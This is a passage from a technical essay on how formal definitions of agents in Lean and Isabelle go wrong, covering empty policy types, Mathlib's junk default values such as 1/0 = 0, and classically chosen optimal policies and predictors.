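An agent can also lose its choices by accident. Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021), in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, follow an earlier formalization by Johannes Hölzl in identifying an action with the probability distribution over next states that it produces. (Isabelle/HOL is another proof assistant.) This simplifies the model, but two actions with the same distribution become one. For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays 1 and the other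 0, and the environment has only one state. There is only one probability distribution over one state, so in this model the agent has only one action, and the reward function can assign it only one payoff. Recording the last machine played as part of the state solves the problem, because each machine then leads to a different state.

### What published definitions require

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In Vajjha and colleagues' definition, the states form a nonempty finite type, as do the actions available at each state. A policy is an element of the dependent product of these action types, as in the Lean examples above. Even a state where the game is over must have an action, so in their turtle example the turtle needs one on the green square. They prove that this example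 satisfies the definition, so their theorems apply to at least one concrete environment.

The proofs that an optimal policy exists need the set of policies to be nonempty as well as finite, because an empty set is finite but has no best element. If there is at least one policy, then there is a best one for each starting state. A greedy rule gives a single policy that is best from every starting state by picking an action at each state that maximizes immediate reward plus discounted future value. This rule also needs at least one action to pick from.

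Chevallier and Fleuriot show how easily a formalization could omit the requirement. Their informal definitions call a state "terminating" if it has no actions, but require a policy to have an available action at every state. Together, these imply that a process with a terminating state has no policies. Their formal definition avoids this by requiring the set of actions to be finite and nonempty at every state. Isabelle/HOL has no dependent products, so they define the policies as a set of ordinary functions that choose an available action at every state. That set would also be empty if one state had no actions, so the problem isn't specific to Lean's type theory.

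They had first tried to build directly on Hölzl's model, in which the valid states are a finite set inside a possibly larger type. Functions in Isabelle are total, so every function needed a value on invalid states too, and every theorem needed an assumption that its states were valid. They gave this up and made the state type itself finite.

*Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2023) also uses Isabelle/HOL but separates the two assumptions. It requires every state to have an action, but assumes finiteness only for the algorithms. Its general model therefore includes processes that have policies but no optimal ones. For example, suppose a process has one state and, for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, an action with reward 1 − 1/n. Every policy has a better one, so "every optimal policy is honest" would be vacuously true. The paper proves that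 an optimal policy exists if each state has finitely many available actions.

One can also attach the guard to an operation. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes a Lean library for neural networks, takes the maximum over actions with a function that requires a nonempty set, so it needs no default value for an empty maximum. In LeanDojo's *TorchLean API*, the operator that computes the value of acting optimally assumes a nonempty type of actions, but the one that evaluates a given policy doesn't, because a policy and a state already supply an action. This keeps each definition as general as possible, but a theorem that uses only the second operator can still be vacuous. The number of states also needs a guard, and LeanDojo's *Finite Stochastic Discounted MDPs* provides one by requiring an initial state.

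In open-source game theory, players submit programs that can read each other's source code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires that every pair of programs in the set of allowed programs halts and produces an action. The empty set meets that condition, so the paper also requires the set to contain every constant program, which means that each action has a program that always plays it. If the original game has an action, the set is then nonempty, and Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

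The constant programs also guard against the opposite extreme, where two programs are in equilibrium only because neither player can switch. This would happen with two CliqueBots if CliqueBot, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, were the only program in the set. With the constant programs available, a player can switch to permanent defection, but the other player's CliqueBot then defects too. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Duclaux and colleagues use in their experiments, switching lowers the player's payoff from 2 to 0, so two CliqueBots are still in equilibrium.

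### Three ways to end a game

Many environments end, and there are at least three ways to formalize this, each of which changes what the resulting theorem is about.

The simplest option is to assume that every state has an action. Ordinary papers often do this in passing. For example, *Synthesis of Optimal Resilient Control Strategies* (2017) assumes there are no "trap states" (states without actions) unless it states otherwise. In Lean, this is easy to see in the theorem statement, and by `isEmpty_pi` a policy exists exactly when the assumption holds. However, the theorem doesn't apply to an environment with a dead end until someone remodels the environment.

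The usual fix is to add a terminal action, "stay", as the only action in the end state. It leads back to the same state and earns no reward. An entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of Isabelle proofs, does this for states outside the intended range, giving each the single action 0 and a reward of zero. A state with one action multiplies the number of policies by 1, so the agent with the door and the corridor again has six policies.

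The extra action is harmless only if its reward suits the definition of value. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until the game ends, and the author mistakenly keeps this reward in the end state. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever gives a total of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −10, so the agent gains nothing by ending the game. A zero reward fixes this for discounted sums but not for long-run averages, because any policy that reaches the end will have an average reward per step of 0, regardless of its earlier rewards.

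Another option is to make actions optional by giving policies the type `(s : S) → Option (A s)`, so that a policy returns either an action or `none` at each state. It must return `none` at the end state, but it can also do so at the door and in the corridor. That makes 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 policies, six of which do nothing in at least one state where the agent could have acted. A theorem about every policy now covers those six too, and may become false. A theorem that some policy is safe may become too easy to prove, because an agent that never acts is often safe.

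In the Lean forum thread *Element of type or proof that it is empty?*, E M (2024) asked how to write a function that returns either an element of a type or a proof that there isn't one. Yaël Dillies suggested the type `α ⊕' IsEmpty α`, which contains the elements of α or, if there are none, a proof that α is empty. A policy with this return type can return no action only where none exists, which removes the six extra policies.

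| Design | Policies with door, corridor and end | What "every policy" covers |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0 | Nothing |
| Assume an action in every state | The theorem doesn't apply | Policies in environments without dead ends |
| Terminal action | 6 | The original policies, each of which stays put at the end |
| Optional action | 12 | The original policies and six that sometimes decline to act |
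| Action or proof that there is none | 6 | The original policies, each of which stops at the end |

Optional actions make sense if the agent can refuse to move. For a game that ends, a terminal action is usually more convenient, because existing theorems about decision processes then apply unchanged. An action-or-proof type describes the end more faithfully, but the formalization still has to define the reward and next state, if any, when no action is available.

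## Default values in utilities, probabilities and optimal values

A Lean function returns a value for every input of its type. Mathlib's real division accepts any two real numbers, so `1 / 0` must be a real number, and Mathlib defines it as 0, a practice called totalizing the operation. Theorists describe agents with sums over an infinite future, averages, conditional probabilities and best achievable values, any of which can fail to exist. A careful reader would notice on paper that such an expression is undefined, but Lean gives it a value, usually 0, which as a utility is an ordinary score that can be higher than others.

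### Why Mathlib defines 1/0

*1/0 = 0* (Wayne, 2018) explains why giving 1/0 a value doesn't make arithmetic inconsistent. The field axioms, which govern addition and multiplication of real numbers, give an inverse to every number except 0. They don't include division, so x/0 can be defined as any value without contradicting them. The schoolbook "proof" that 1 = 2 starts from 1 × 0 = 2 × 0 and cancels the zeros. This fails in Lean because dividing both sides by 0 gives only 0 = 0, and cancelling would need the lemma a/a = 1, which has the hypothesis a ≠ 0.

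Setting x/0 to 0 is better than setting it to a value such as 19, because more laws hold without exception. If x/0 were 19, then (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c would fail at c = 0, with 19 on the left and 38 on the right. With 0, both sides are 0. The law a × (b/c) = b × (a/c) also holds without assuming c ≠ 0, though a/a = 1 still requires a ≠ 0. Someone who rearranges a formula with six denominators can therefore often skip proving that each is nonzero. Jireh Loreaux defends the convention along these lines in *Unsatisfying conventions?*, a forum thread started by Tang (2025). He writes that it moves the burden from writing an expression to proving things about it.

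The alternatives also have drawbacks. Division could require a proof that the denominator isn't zero. *Adventures in Formalization 4* (Mario, 2015) quotes an email from Dominic Mulligan saying that the proof assistant Agda does this and tries to find the proof itself. Mathlib has a similar operation, written `/ₚ`. When Boldt complained about the usual convention in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions* (2025), Loreaux suggested he try writing 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with `/ₚ`. Just writing the expression that way requires proofs that 3, 5 and 22/15 aren't zero.

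An operation could also return "undefined" as an extra value. Tang asked why derivatives don't work like this. Loreaux replied that nobody could then take a second derivative directly, because the first derivative would no longer be a function from real numbers to real numbers. Extracting the real-valued function would require another operation, which would need a proof of differentiability.

A third proposal, from *Opaque junk values for partial functions* (Voss, 2023), is to keep the default but hide it behind a function that Lean can't unfold, so that nobody could prove 1 − 2 = 3 − 6 in the natural numbers. Gabriel Ebner pointed out that if every operation shared one such function, people could still prove that x/0 equals x modulo 0. Even with a separate function for each operation, (a/b)² + 1 > 0 would be provable for b = 0, because the hidden value is still a number.

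Changing the logic is an alternative to using default values. Harrison (1996), in *Partial functions and undefined terms*, describes IMPS, a proof system in which a term may have no value and any basic claim about such a term is false. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects to the related idea of a third truth value because it gives up classical logic for little benefit.

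### What the convention does to a statement

Boldt's complaint was mainly about reading theorems. When he sees a/b = 0, he concludes that a is 0 without considering that b might be. Harrison makes a similar point about derivatives. On paper, an equation for the derivative of f also asserts that f is differentiable, but in a totalized system the equation can hold by accident when f isn't. Mathlib sets the derivative to 0 wherever a function isn't differentiable, so its lemma that the derivative is 0 at a local minimum doesn't need to assume differentiability. The lemma therefore covers |x| at 0, where the graph has a corner. This is convenient, but a reader could wrongly conclude that |x| is flat at 0.

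A well-designed library can limit the problems that default values cause. Boldt's example was the formula for changing variables in an integral, which Mathlib states without assuming that the function is integrable. He worried that one side might be 0 because the integral doesn't exist, while the other happened to be 0. Sébastien Gouëzel replied by pointing to the adjacent theorem, which shows that one side is integrable exactly when the other is, so the two theorems together give the textbook result.

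Reid Barton, writing in Voss's thread, thought the accepted wisdom was wrong. He argued that to use an expression, you nearly always need to know the facts that make it meaningful, and that without them you might as well have written 37. If the operation takes those facts as inputs, later automation can use them too. Eric Wieser said this works well for a union of finite sets that requires a proof that they don't overlap, because sums over the union then split without further conditions. He added that such operations often need two versions of every lemma.

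The defenders of default values seem to be right about general libraries, because many people check and reuse the lemmas. Their case is weaker for a new definition of an agent's utility. A guard on a lemma protects a proof only if the proof uses that lemma. The proof of `safe_optimal` compares V(p) with V(q) without unfolding the definition of V, so it uses no division lemma that would require a nonzero denominator.

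Another drawback of deliberately relying on a default is that it might change. In *guaranteed junk value*, Buzzard (2024) had a series whose first term made no mathematical sense but happened to be 0 in Lean, as he wanted. He asked whether he could count on that, and recalled that the value of the square root of −1 had changed at least once. The inverse of 0 is a safer default, because Mathlib's definition of a field requires it to be 0.

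### The zeta function at 1

A default can also travel through a long definition and come out as an unfamiliar number. The Riemann zeta function has no value at s = 1, because it grows without limit as s approaches 1. Mathlib builds it from a related function, here Λ₀, that has a value everywhere. For s ≠ 0, Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* gives the formula

ζ(s) = (Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)) / (π^(−s/2) Γ(s/2)).

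At s = 1 the denominator is 1. In the numerator, Λ₀(1) is about 0.023, the next term is 1, and the last is 1/0, which Lean evaluates to 0. So ζ(1) is about 0.023 − 1 − 0 = −0.977. This value is a side effect of Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0, not a deliberate choice. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) give the exact value in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* as ½(γ − log 4π), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

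The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of ζ has real part ½, except the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If Mathlib's default value for ζ(1) had been 0, s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and a formal statement that did not exclude it would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Loeffler and Stoll report that Mathlib's first statement of the hypothesis omitted this exclusion.

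The current statement, which Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* reproduces, is that every complex zero of Mathlib's zeta function, other than the trivial zeros and the point s = 1, has real part ½.

The condition `s ≠ 1` is redundant, since Mathlib contains a proof that ζ(1) ≠ 0 under its conventions. It is still useful because it lets readers check the statement without knowing about Euler's constant. According to MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis*, two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved in November 2026 matches this standard statement, so his result doesn't depend on the value assigned to ζ(1).

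A default value of 0 makes a naive formal version of the extended Riemann hypothesis provably false, although the real conjecture is still open. The hypothesis concerns the Dedekind zeta functions, one for each number field, which Mathlib defines only by an infinite series. At s = ¾ the series diverges, so Lean evaluates it to 0, and the function appears to have a zero with real part ¾, which the hypothesis rules out. Google DeepMind's page leaves the hypothesis unstated until Mathlib has the proper extension of these functions.

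### The defaults an agent theorist will meet

The supremum of a set of real numbers is its least upper bound, if it has one. Theorists use it to define the best value any policy can achieve. The table lists the defaults that matter most for agents and the Mathlib lemma that establishes each.

| Expression | Value in Lean | Lemma |
|---|---|---|
| x / 0, for real x | 0 | `div_zero` |
| a − b, for natural numbers a ≤ b | 0 | `Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le` |
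| log 0 | 0 | `Real.log_zero` |
| Supremum of the empty set of reals | 0 | `Real.sSup_empty` |
| Supremum of a set of reals with no upper bound | 0 | `Real.sSup_of_not_bddAbove` |
| Sum of a series that isn't summable | 0 | `tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable` |
| Integral of a function that isn't integrable | 0 | `MeasureTheory.integral_undef` |
| A measure conditioned on an event of measure 0 | The zero measure | `ProbabilityTheory.cond_eq_zero_of_meas_eq_zero` |
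| ∞ converted to a real number | 0 | `ENNReal.toReal_top` |

The zero measure assigns 0 to every event, including the whole sample space, so it isn't a probability distribution. Mathlib also defines the real logarithm for negative numbers. Joseph Myers notes in Voss's thread that several of Mathlib's real functions agree, outside their usual domain, with the real part of the corresponding complex function. For the logarithm, this means log(−x) = log x.

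These values also depend on the number system. In Mathlib's type `ENNReal`, which consists of the nonnegative real numbers and ∞, 1/0 is ∞, and so is the supremum of a set with no finite upper bound.

### Reward forever is worth less than reward once

Suppose a formalization defines the value of a policy as the undiscounted sum of its rewards. If a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, its sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which diverges, so Lean evaluates it to 0. A policy that earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards has a value of 1. The second policy is therefore provably better than the first.

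Negative rewards make the mistake easier to make. An author who wants an agent to leave a maze quickly might give it a reward of −1 for every step until it gets out. A policy that leaves after three steps has value −3. A policy that walks in circles forever has value −1 − 1 − 1 − …, which is 0 in Lean. Since no policy can have a positive value, walking in circles is optimal.

Expected utilities have the same problem. In the St Petersburg game, a player receives 2ⁿ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each outcome adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the expected payoff, so the sum is again 1 + 1 + 1 + … Mathlib's integral for the expectation defaults to 0, which makes the game worth less than a guaranteed cent, even though the player always receives at least two dollars.

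The obvious fix is to assume that the rewards are summable. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this holds for every policy, so one proof is enough. The policy that earns 1 forever then has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the other policy has value 1. In the maze, leaving after three steps has value −2.71 and circling forever has value −10. However, the theorem no longer covers undiscounted problems, such as the original maze problem.

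Mathlib's `Summable` is stricter than ordinary convergence because it requires the sum to be the same in every order. The rewards 1, −½, ⅓, −¼, … add up to log 2 in the order given, but rearranging them can change the total. They are therefore not `Summable`, and Mathlib's usual infinite sum gives them the default value 0. A proof that the running totals converge is not enough to rule out this default. Defining the value as the limit of the running totals handles this case, but the definition also needs a hypothesis that the limit exists, because Mathlib's limit operation has a default as well.

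Changing the type to `ENNReal` works if rewards are never negative. Every series then has a sum, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … is ∞. For the maze, the author can count steps and look for the policy with the lowest total, so that circling forever gives ∞. But `ENNReal` can't mix gains and losses, and it can't distinguish between infinite totals, so a policy that earns 2 at every step ties with one that earns 1. Converting the total back to a real number doesn't help, because ∞ becomes 0.

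### An optimal value below almost every policy

An agent names a natural number n and receives n dollars. The policy of naming n has value n, so the set of achievable values {0, 1, 2, …} has no upper bound. If a Lean formalization defines the optimal value V* as the supremum of this set in the real numbers, then V* = 0.

Every policy except the worst one, which names 0, now has a value greater than V*. If the formalization then defines a policy as optimal when its value equals V*, the worst policy is the only optimal one. Lean will accept a proof that a unique optimal policy exists, and the theorem isn't vacuous, because the policy that names 0 is a witness.

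Adding an end state with no actions causes a similar fault. This makes the policy type empty, as in the previous section, so the set of achievable values is empty and V* is again 0. If all rewards in the environment are negative, 0 looks like an optimal value that no policy quite reaches.

The definition of V* works as intended under two hypotheses, that at least one policy exists and that the policies' values have an upper bound. Both hold automatically for the agent at the door and in the corridor because it has six policies. With infinitely many policies, the author has to prove the bound. Rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 are enough, because no policy's value can then exceed 10. It is useful to try proving early that V(p) ≤ V* for every policy p. Mathlib's standard lemma for this, `le_ciSup`, requires a proof of the bound, so an author who has forgotten that hypothesis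 will notice that it is missing.

One can also define optimality without the supremum. Under `safe_optimal`, a policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher value, so the number-naming agent correctly has no optimal policy. This definition needs no guard, but it provides no optimal value for measuring how far a policy falls short.

In the extended real numbers, which include ∞ and −∞, V* is ∞ for the number-naming agent and −∞ for an agent with no policies. Both values are reasonable, but subtraction causes problems. The shortfall V* − V(p) is ∞ for every policy of the number-naming agent, so it can't rank them. If a policy could have infinite value, its shortfall would be ∞ − ∞, which Mathlib sets to −∞, so the larger type would still produce a junk value.

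### The agent that takes five dollars

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its utility is the number of dollars it gets. One might call it rational if the action it takes has the highest expected utility, conditional on taking that action. The conditional expected utility of an action is the probability-weighted utility of the outcomes in which the agent takes it, divided by the probability that the agent takes it. When each action has a certain payoff, this is

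```lean
noncomputable def condEU (P u : Bool → ℝ) (a : Bool) : ℝ :=
  P a * u a / P a

theorem never_taken (P u : Bool → ℝ) (a : Bool)
    (h : P a = 0) : condEU P u a = 0 := by
  simp [condEU, h]
```

Here the type `Bool` has two elements, one for each bill, `P a` is the probability of action `a`, and `u a` is its payoff. According to the theorem, an action the agent never takes has conditional expected utility 0, whatever its payoff.

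Suppose the agent is certain to take the five. That action scores 1 × 5 / 1 = 5, and taking the ten scores 0 × 10 / 0 = 0 in Lean, so the agent counts as rational.

Choosing a different default for 1/0 wouldn't help. As Harrison notes, if division means multiplying by an inverse, then 0/0 is 0 whatever the inverse of 0 is, because 0 times any real number is 0. Using Mathlib's conditional measures instead of explicit division gives the same answer. Conditioning on the event that the agent takes the ten produces the zero measure, under which every expectation is 0.

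Subtracting 20 from both payoffs makes the five worth −15 and the ten worth −10. In expected utility theory, adding a constant to every utility leaves all preferences unchanged. But the agent that takes the five now scores −15 for its own action and 0 for the other, and the agent that takes the ten scores −10 for its own action and 0 for the other, so both fail.

With payoffs of 5 + c and 10 + c, the verdicts on deterministic agents depend on c as follows:

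| Constant added | Always takes five | Always takes ten |
|---|---|---|
| c ≥ −5 | Passes | Passes |
| −10 ≤ c < −5 | Fails | Passes |
| c < −10 | Fails | Fails |

The middle row gives the right answers only by luck. In the last row, even randomizing doesn't make an agent rational if rationality requires every action it might take to be best. An agent that takes each bill with positive probability gets the true payoffs for both, but it sometimes takes the five. So when c is below −10, there are no rational agents, and every theorem about them is vacuous.

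The setting comes from the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Their agent knows its own source code and chooses by searching for proofs about what each action would lead to. Suppose it finds a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". It will then take the five. This makes the first half true, and the second half is true as well, because classical logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. With enough time to search, the agent may therefore find the proof and take the five.

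In both cases, the agent's own choice prevents a fair valuation of the ten, and the resulting 0 makes the choice look justified. But Demski and Garrabrant's problem lies in the agent's reasoning and does not depend on totalized division. The 0 there comes from the particular statement the agent considers, and 1 or 4 would have worked equally well. In the Lean example, the mistake is in the author's definition of rationality, regardless of whether the agent reasons well or at all. The value is always exactly 0, so adding a constant to the payoffs changes the verdict.

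The natural fix is to require a nonzero denominator, but the effect depends on where the requirement is placed. If the definition compares the chosen action only with actions of positive probability, a deterministic agent has no other action to compare, so both deterministic agents pass for every c. If the theorem instead assumes that every action has positive probability, the valuations are correct. For an agent that takes the five with probability 0.99, they are 5 and 10, so the agent fails. An agent that takes the ten with probability 0.99 also fails, unless the definition is weakened to require only that the most likely action be best. The assumption also excludes deterministic agents, which the theorem was probably meant to cover.

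If an undefined expectation returns `none`, the author must decide how `none` compares with 5. Optional values are commonly ordered with `none` below every number, and under that ordering the agent that takes the 5 passes again.

A better repair is to include in the model a function that assigns a distribution over outcomes to each action, taken or not, instead of inferring payoffs from what the agent does. The ten is then worth 10 by assumption, the agent that takes the five fails, and adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change either result. But the modeler has to specify what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This is easy for a bill on a table, but how to do it for an agent that is part of its environment is the question behind the five-and-ten problem.

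### Zero distance between opposites

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P = (p₁, p₂, …) and Q = (q₁, q₂, …) it is

D(P‖Q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

The KL divergence of P from Q is never negative, is 0 only when P = Q, and is infinite if P gives positive probability to an event that has probability 0 under Q. A common way to keep an agent's policy close to a trusted one is to subtract a multiple of this divergence from the agent's reward.

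Suppose that in some state the trusted policy always waits and the agent always opens the door. With opening listed first, the agent's distribution is P = (1, 0) and the trusted policy's is Q = (0, 1). With Lean's real logarithm, the first term of the divergence is 1 × log(1/0) = log 0 = 0, and the second is 0 × log(0/1) = 0. The divergence is therefore 0 instead of infinite, so the agent receives no penalty for doing the opposite of what the trusted policy does.

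The second term is correct. Textbooks adopt the convention that 0 log 0 is 0, and in Lean this holds without a special case. The same default value of log 0 causes a problem in the first term.

The formula can even give a negative divergence. Let P = (½, ½) and Q = (1, 0). The first term is ½ log ½, about −0.347, and the second is ½ log(½/0) = 0, so the total is −0.347. An attempt to prove that the divergence is never negative will therefore fail, and that failure is a warning about the definition.

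The effect of this default on a theorem depends on whether the divergence appears in the conclusion or in a hypothesis. If the conclusion is that an agent's policy has divergence at most 0.01 from the trusted one, the default makes the theorem too easy to prove. If this bound is a hypothesis, the default means it also holds for policies that have nothing in common with the trusted one, so the theorem is stronger than intended and probably false. Such bounds appear as hypotheses in work on natural latents, for example.

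The guard is absolute continuity, the condition that pᵢ = 0 whenever qᵢ = 0. It excludes exactly the comparisons with infinite divergence. A theorem that compares many policies with one reference needs this condition for each policy, unless the reference gives every action positive probability. Assuming that the reference does so is simpler, but it rules out a deterministic reference whenever there is more than one action.

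Mathlib's own divergence, `InformationTheory.klDiv`, avoids this problem by taking values in `ENNReal` and returning ∞ when absolute continuity fails. It is usually better than a handwritten formula, but rewards are real numbers, so the author has to convert between types to combine the two. Converting the divergence to a real number turns ∞ into 0, which repeats the original mistake. Converting the reward to an extended real number correctly gives −∞ for a finite reward minus ∞, but the author then has to prove things about extended real numbers, where tactics for ordinary algebra are less useful because subtraction no longer obeys the usual laws.

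### Regret that can't go below zero

Regret is the reward an agent could have had minus the reward it got. Rewards counted in whole coins can be represented as natural numbers, but natural-number subtraction in Lean returns 0 when the second number is larger. Mathlib's *Partial predecessor and partial subtraction on the natural numbers* calls this result a "garbage value".

Suppose the best policy earns 10 coins and the agent earns 7, so the regret is 10 − 7 = 3. If a Lean definition reverses the subtraction by mistake and uses natural numbers, the result is 7 − 10 = 0, because natural-number subtraction in Lean returns 0 when the result would be negative. No policy earns more than the best one, so every policy then has regret 0, and a theorem that a particular learning algorithm has no regret would hold for any algorithm. With real numbers, the same mistake would give −3, which is obviously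 wrong.

Truncation can also produce positive regret when the true regret is 0. Suppose a fixed action would earn 0 and then 10 over two rounds, while the agent earns 10 and then 0. Both earn 10 in total, so the agent's regret relative to that action is 0. Computing each round's regret in the natural numbers before adding them gives 0 instead of −10 for the first round and 10 for the second, for a total of 10.

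Moving to the integers repairs both mistakes, provided the conversion comes before the subtraction:

```lean
example : (7 : ℕ) - 10 = 0 := by norm_num
example : ((7 - 10 : ℕ) : ℤ) = 0 := by norm_num
example : (7 : ℤ) - 10 = -3 := by norm_num
```

The second line subtracts first and converts the truncated result, so it has the same problem as the first. After moving to the integers, the author has to prove that regret is nonnegative wherever a proof relies on it. This adds little work, and the proof will fail if the subtraction is the wrong way round.

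Staying in the natural numbers requires the condition that the agent's reward is at most the reward it could have had. This condition holds for total regret against the best policy, but it is false in the first of the two rounds above, even though nothing is wrong with the problem.

Mathlib also has a partial subtraction, `Nat.psub`, which returns `some 3` for 10 and 7 and `none` for 7 and 10. The `none` makes the reversed subtraction obvious, but adding optional numbers requires a rule for missing ones. In the two-round example, the first round gives `none`. Counting it as 0 gives the wrong total of 10 again, and treating the whole sum as undefined discards a regret that is well defined.

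## Agents and predictors supplied by classical choice

A default can also stand in for a whole policy, usually in a definition that relies on `Classical.choice`. This axiom produces an object from only a proof that one exists, so theorists can use it to define optimal policies and perfect predictors that nobody could compute.

In practice, people use `Classical.choose`, which takes a proof that some x has a property and returns such an x, and `Classical.choose_spec`, which proves that the result has the property. Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice*, a set of course notes, introduces them with the polynomial x⁵ + x + 37. By the fundamental theorem of algebra, it has a complex root, so `choose` can return one. The polynomial has five complex roots, one of them real. No proof in Lean can show whether the chosen root is the real one, because the axiom guarantees only that it is a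 root.

### The optimal policy when there is none

Lean's *Axioms and Computation* defines the inverse of a function f with a common pattern: if some input gives the output b, choose one, and otherwise return a default. The same pattern produces "the optimal policy":

```lean
import Mathlib

open Classical in
noncomputable def best {P : Type} [Inhabited P] (V : P → ℝ) : P :=
  if h : ∃ p, ∀ q, V q ≤ V p then Classical.choose h else default

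theorem best_is_optimal {P : Type} [Inhabited P] (V : P → ℝ)
    (h : ∃ p, ∀ q, V q ≤ V p) : ∀ q, V q ≤ V (best V) := by
  rw [best, dif_pos h]
  exact Classical.choose_spec h

theorem best_is_default {P : Type} [Inhabited P] (V : P → ℝ)
    (h : ¬ ∃ p, ∀ q, V q ≤ V p) : best V = default := by
  rw [best, dif_neg h]
```

`Inhabited P` supplies a default policy. `open Classical in` lets the definition branch on whether an optimum exists, even if no algorithm could decide that. Lean can't generate code for a definition that gets data from choice, so it requires the definition to be marked `noncomputable`.

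In the earlier example, policy n earns 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. No policy is optimal, so `best V` is the default. If the default is the first policy, then "the optimal policy" earns 0, which is less than every other policy.

Numbering these policies with Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0, causes a further problem. Lean gives 1/0 the junk value 0, so policy 0 would earn 1 − 1/0 = 1 and be the only optimal policy. Writing the payoff as 1 − 1/(n + 1) avoids this.

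"Every optimal policy is honest" is still vacuous when no optimum exists, but the problem with "`best V` is honest" is harder to diagnose. If the default policy does nothing, it is probably honest, so the theorem can be proved and its opposite can't. Trying to prove the opposite conclusion, a test that exposes contradictory hypotheses, therefore won't detect this problem. The theorem needs the hypothesis that an optimum exists, but its proof may work without it.

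Ties cause a milder problem. If one honest and one dishonest policy share the highest value, Lean can prove neither that `best V` is honest nor that it isn't. Olšák (2026), in *marking definitions as arbitrary*, gives this as a reason to track definitions that depend on arbitrary choices, since claims that avoid such definitions are more likely to be provable or disprovable. He doesn't think "this function doesn't depend on what choice returns" can be stated as a lemma in Lean, so tracking this dependence would take an outside tool or a tag on the definition.

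Choice returns the same result whenever it is given the same property, so it can coordinate agents that never communicated. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and avoid a crash if both keep left or both keep right. An author defines each driver's side as `choose` applied to a proof that some side is safe if both use it. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the drivers always pick the same side, and "the drivers never crash" has a one-line proof. The definition removes the original problem of how the drivers would settle on the same side.

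### An agent that solves the halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Here is a proof that something can:

```lean
theorem halting_solver (Program : Type) (Halts : Program → Prop) :
    ∃ f : Program → Bool, ∀ c, f c = true ↔ Halts c := by
  classical
  exact ⟨fun c => decide (Halts c), fun c => by simp⟩
```

In classical logic each program either halts or doesn't, so there is a function that returns `true` for those that halt and `false` for the rest. If an agent is any function from questions to answers, then some agent solves the halting problem. The proof uses no facts about programs or halting, so replacing `Halts` with "never harms anyone" proves that some agent correctly judges whether each program is safe.

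Turing's theorem is about computable functions, and Mathlib has a predicate for those. With `Code` as Mathlib's type of programs, the corrected claim is

`∃ f : Code → Bool, Computable f ∧ ∀ c, f c = true ↔ (c.eval 0).Dom`

where the last part means that c halts on input 0. Mathlib's `ComputablePred.halting_problem` refutes it.

A Lean definition can lack the `noncomputable` mark and still fail Mathlib's `Computable` predicate, so the mark is no substitute for the predicate. Roux (2024) asked in *non-computable non-non-computables?* whether such definitions exist, and Mario Carneiro wrote one that decides halting and proved with Mathlib that it isn't `Computable`. He used a function that only calls itself, forever. Lean allows this for functions marked `partial`, provided the result type has an element, and treats the function in proofs as returning some unknown element of that type. Carneiro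 chose a result type that contains only correct answers to "does this program halt?", so the unknown element has to be correct. He explained that the missing mark means only that Lean can generate code, which may run forever.

A computable function can also have a definition that Lean requires to be marked `noncomputable`. For example, a function that ignores its input and returns `true` if P = NP and `false` otherwise is constant, so some short program computes it, but a definition that gets the answer from choice needs the mark. For the same reason, some computable function trivially gives the correct answer to whether one particular program halts, since either "always yes" or "always no" is correct. Computability is a restriction only if one function has to handle infinitely many cases.

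Roux's question came from a project to work out which of about 4,700 equations imply which others. He worried that "there exists a complete table of implications" would impress nobody, because it is easy to prove without working out the implications. Carneiro suggested stating the result as an explicit list of implications and non-implications, with a proof that the rest of the table follows from it.

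### A perfect predictor of every agent

Let `Does x a` mean that agent x takes action a.

```lean
theorem perfect_predictor (Agent Action : Type)
    (Does : Agent → Action → Prop)
    (acts : ∀ x, ∃ a, Does x a) :
    ∃ predict : Agent → Action, ∀ x, Does x (predict x) :=
  ⟨fun x => Classical.choose (acts x),
   fun x => Classical.choose_spec (acts x)⟩
```

If each agent takes exactly one action, `predict` is never wrong, even when many actions are available. This differs from the earlier example, where prediction was trivial because only one action was available. If the formalization represents agents as functions from states to actions, the proof is even easier and doesn't need choice, because the predictor returns the policy it receives as input.

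The claim is false if agents are programs with at least two possible actions and the predictor must be a program that always answers. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an agent that runs the predictor on the agent's own source code and then takes a different action from the one predicted. Since the predictor always answers, the agent always acts, and the prediction is wrong. The predictor supplied by choice avoids this refutation only because no program can compute it.

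If the predictor has to answer only for agents that eventually act, the claim is true again but uninteresting, because the predictor can run the agent and report what it did. This predictor never answers for the contrary agent, because each program waits for the other.

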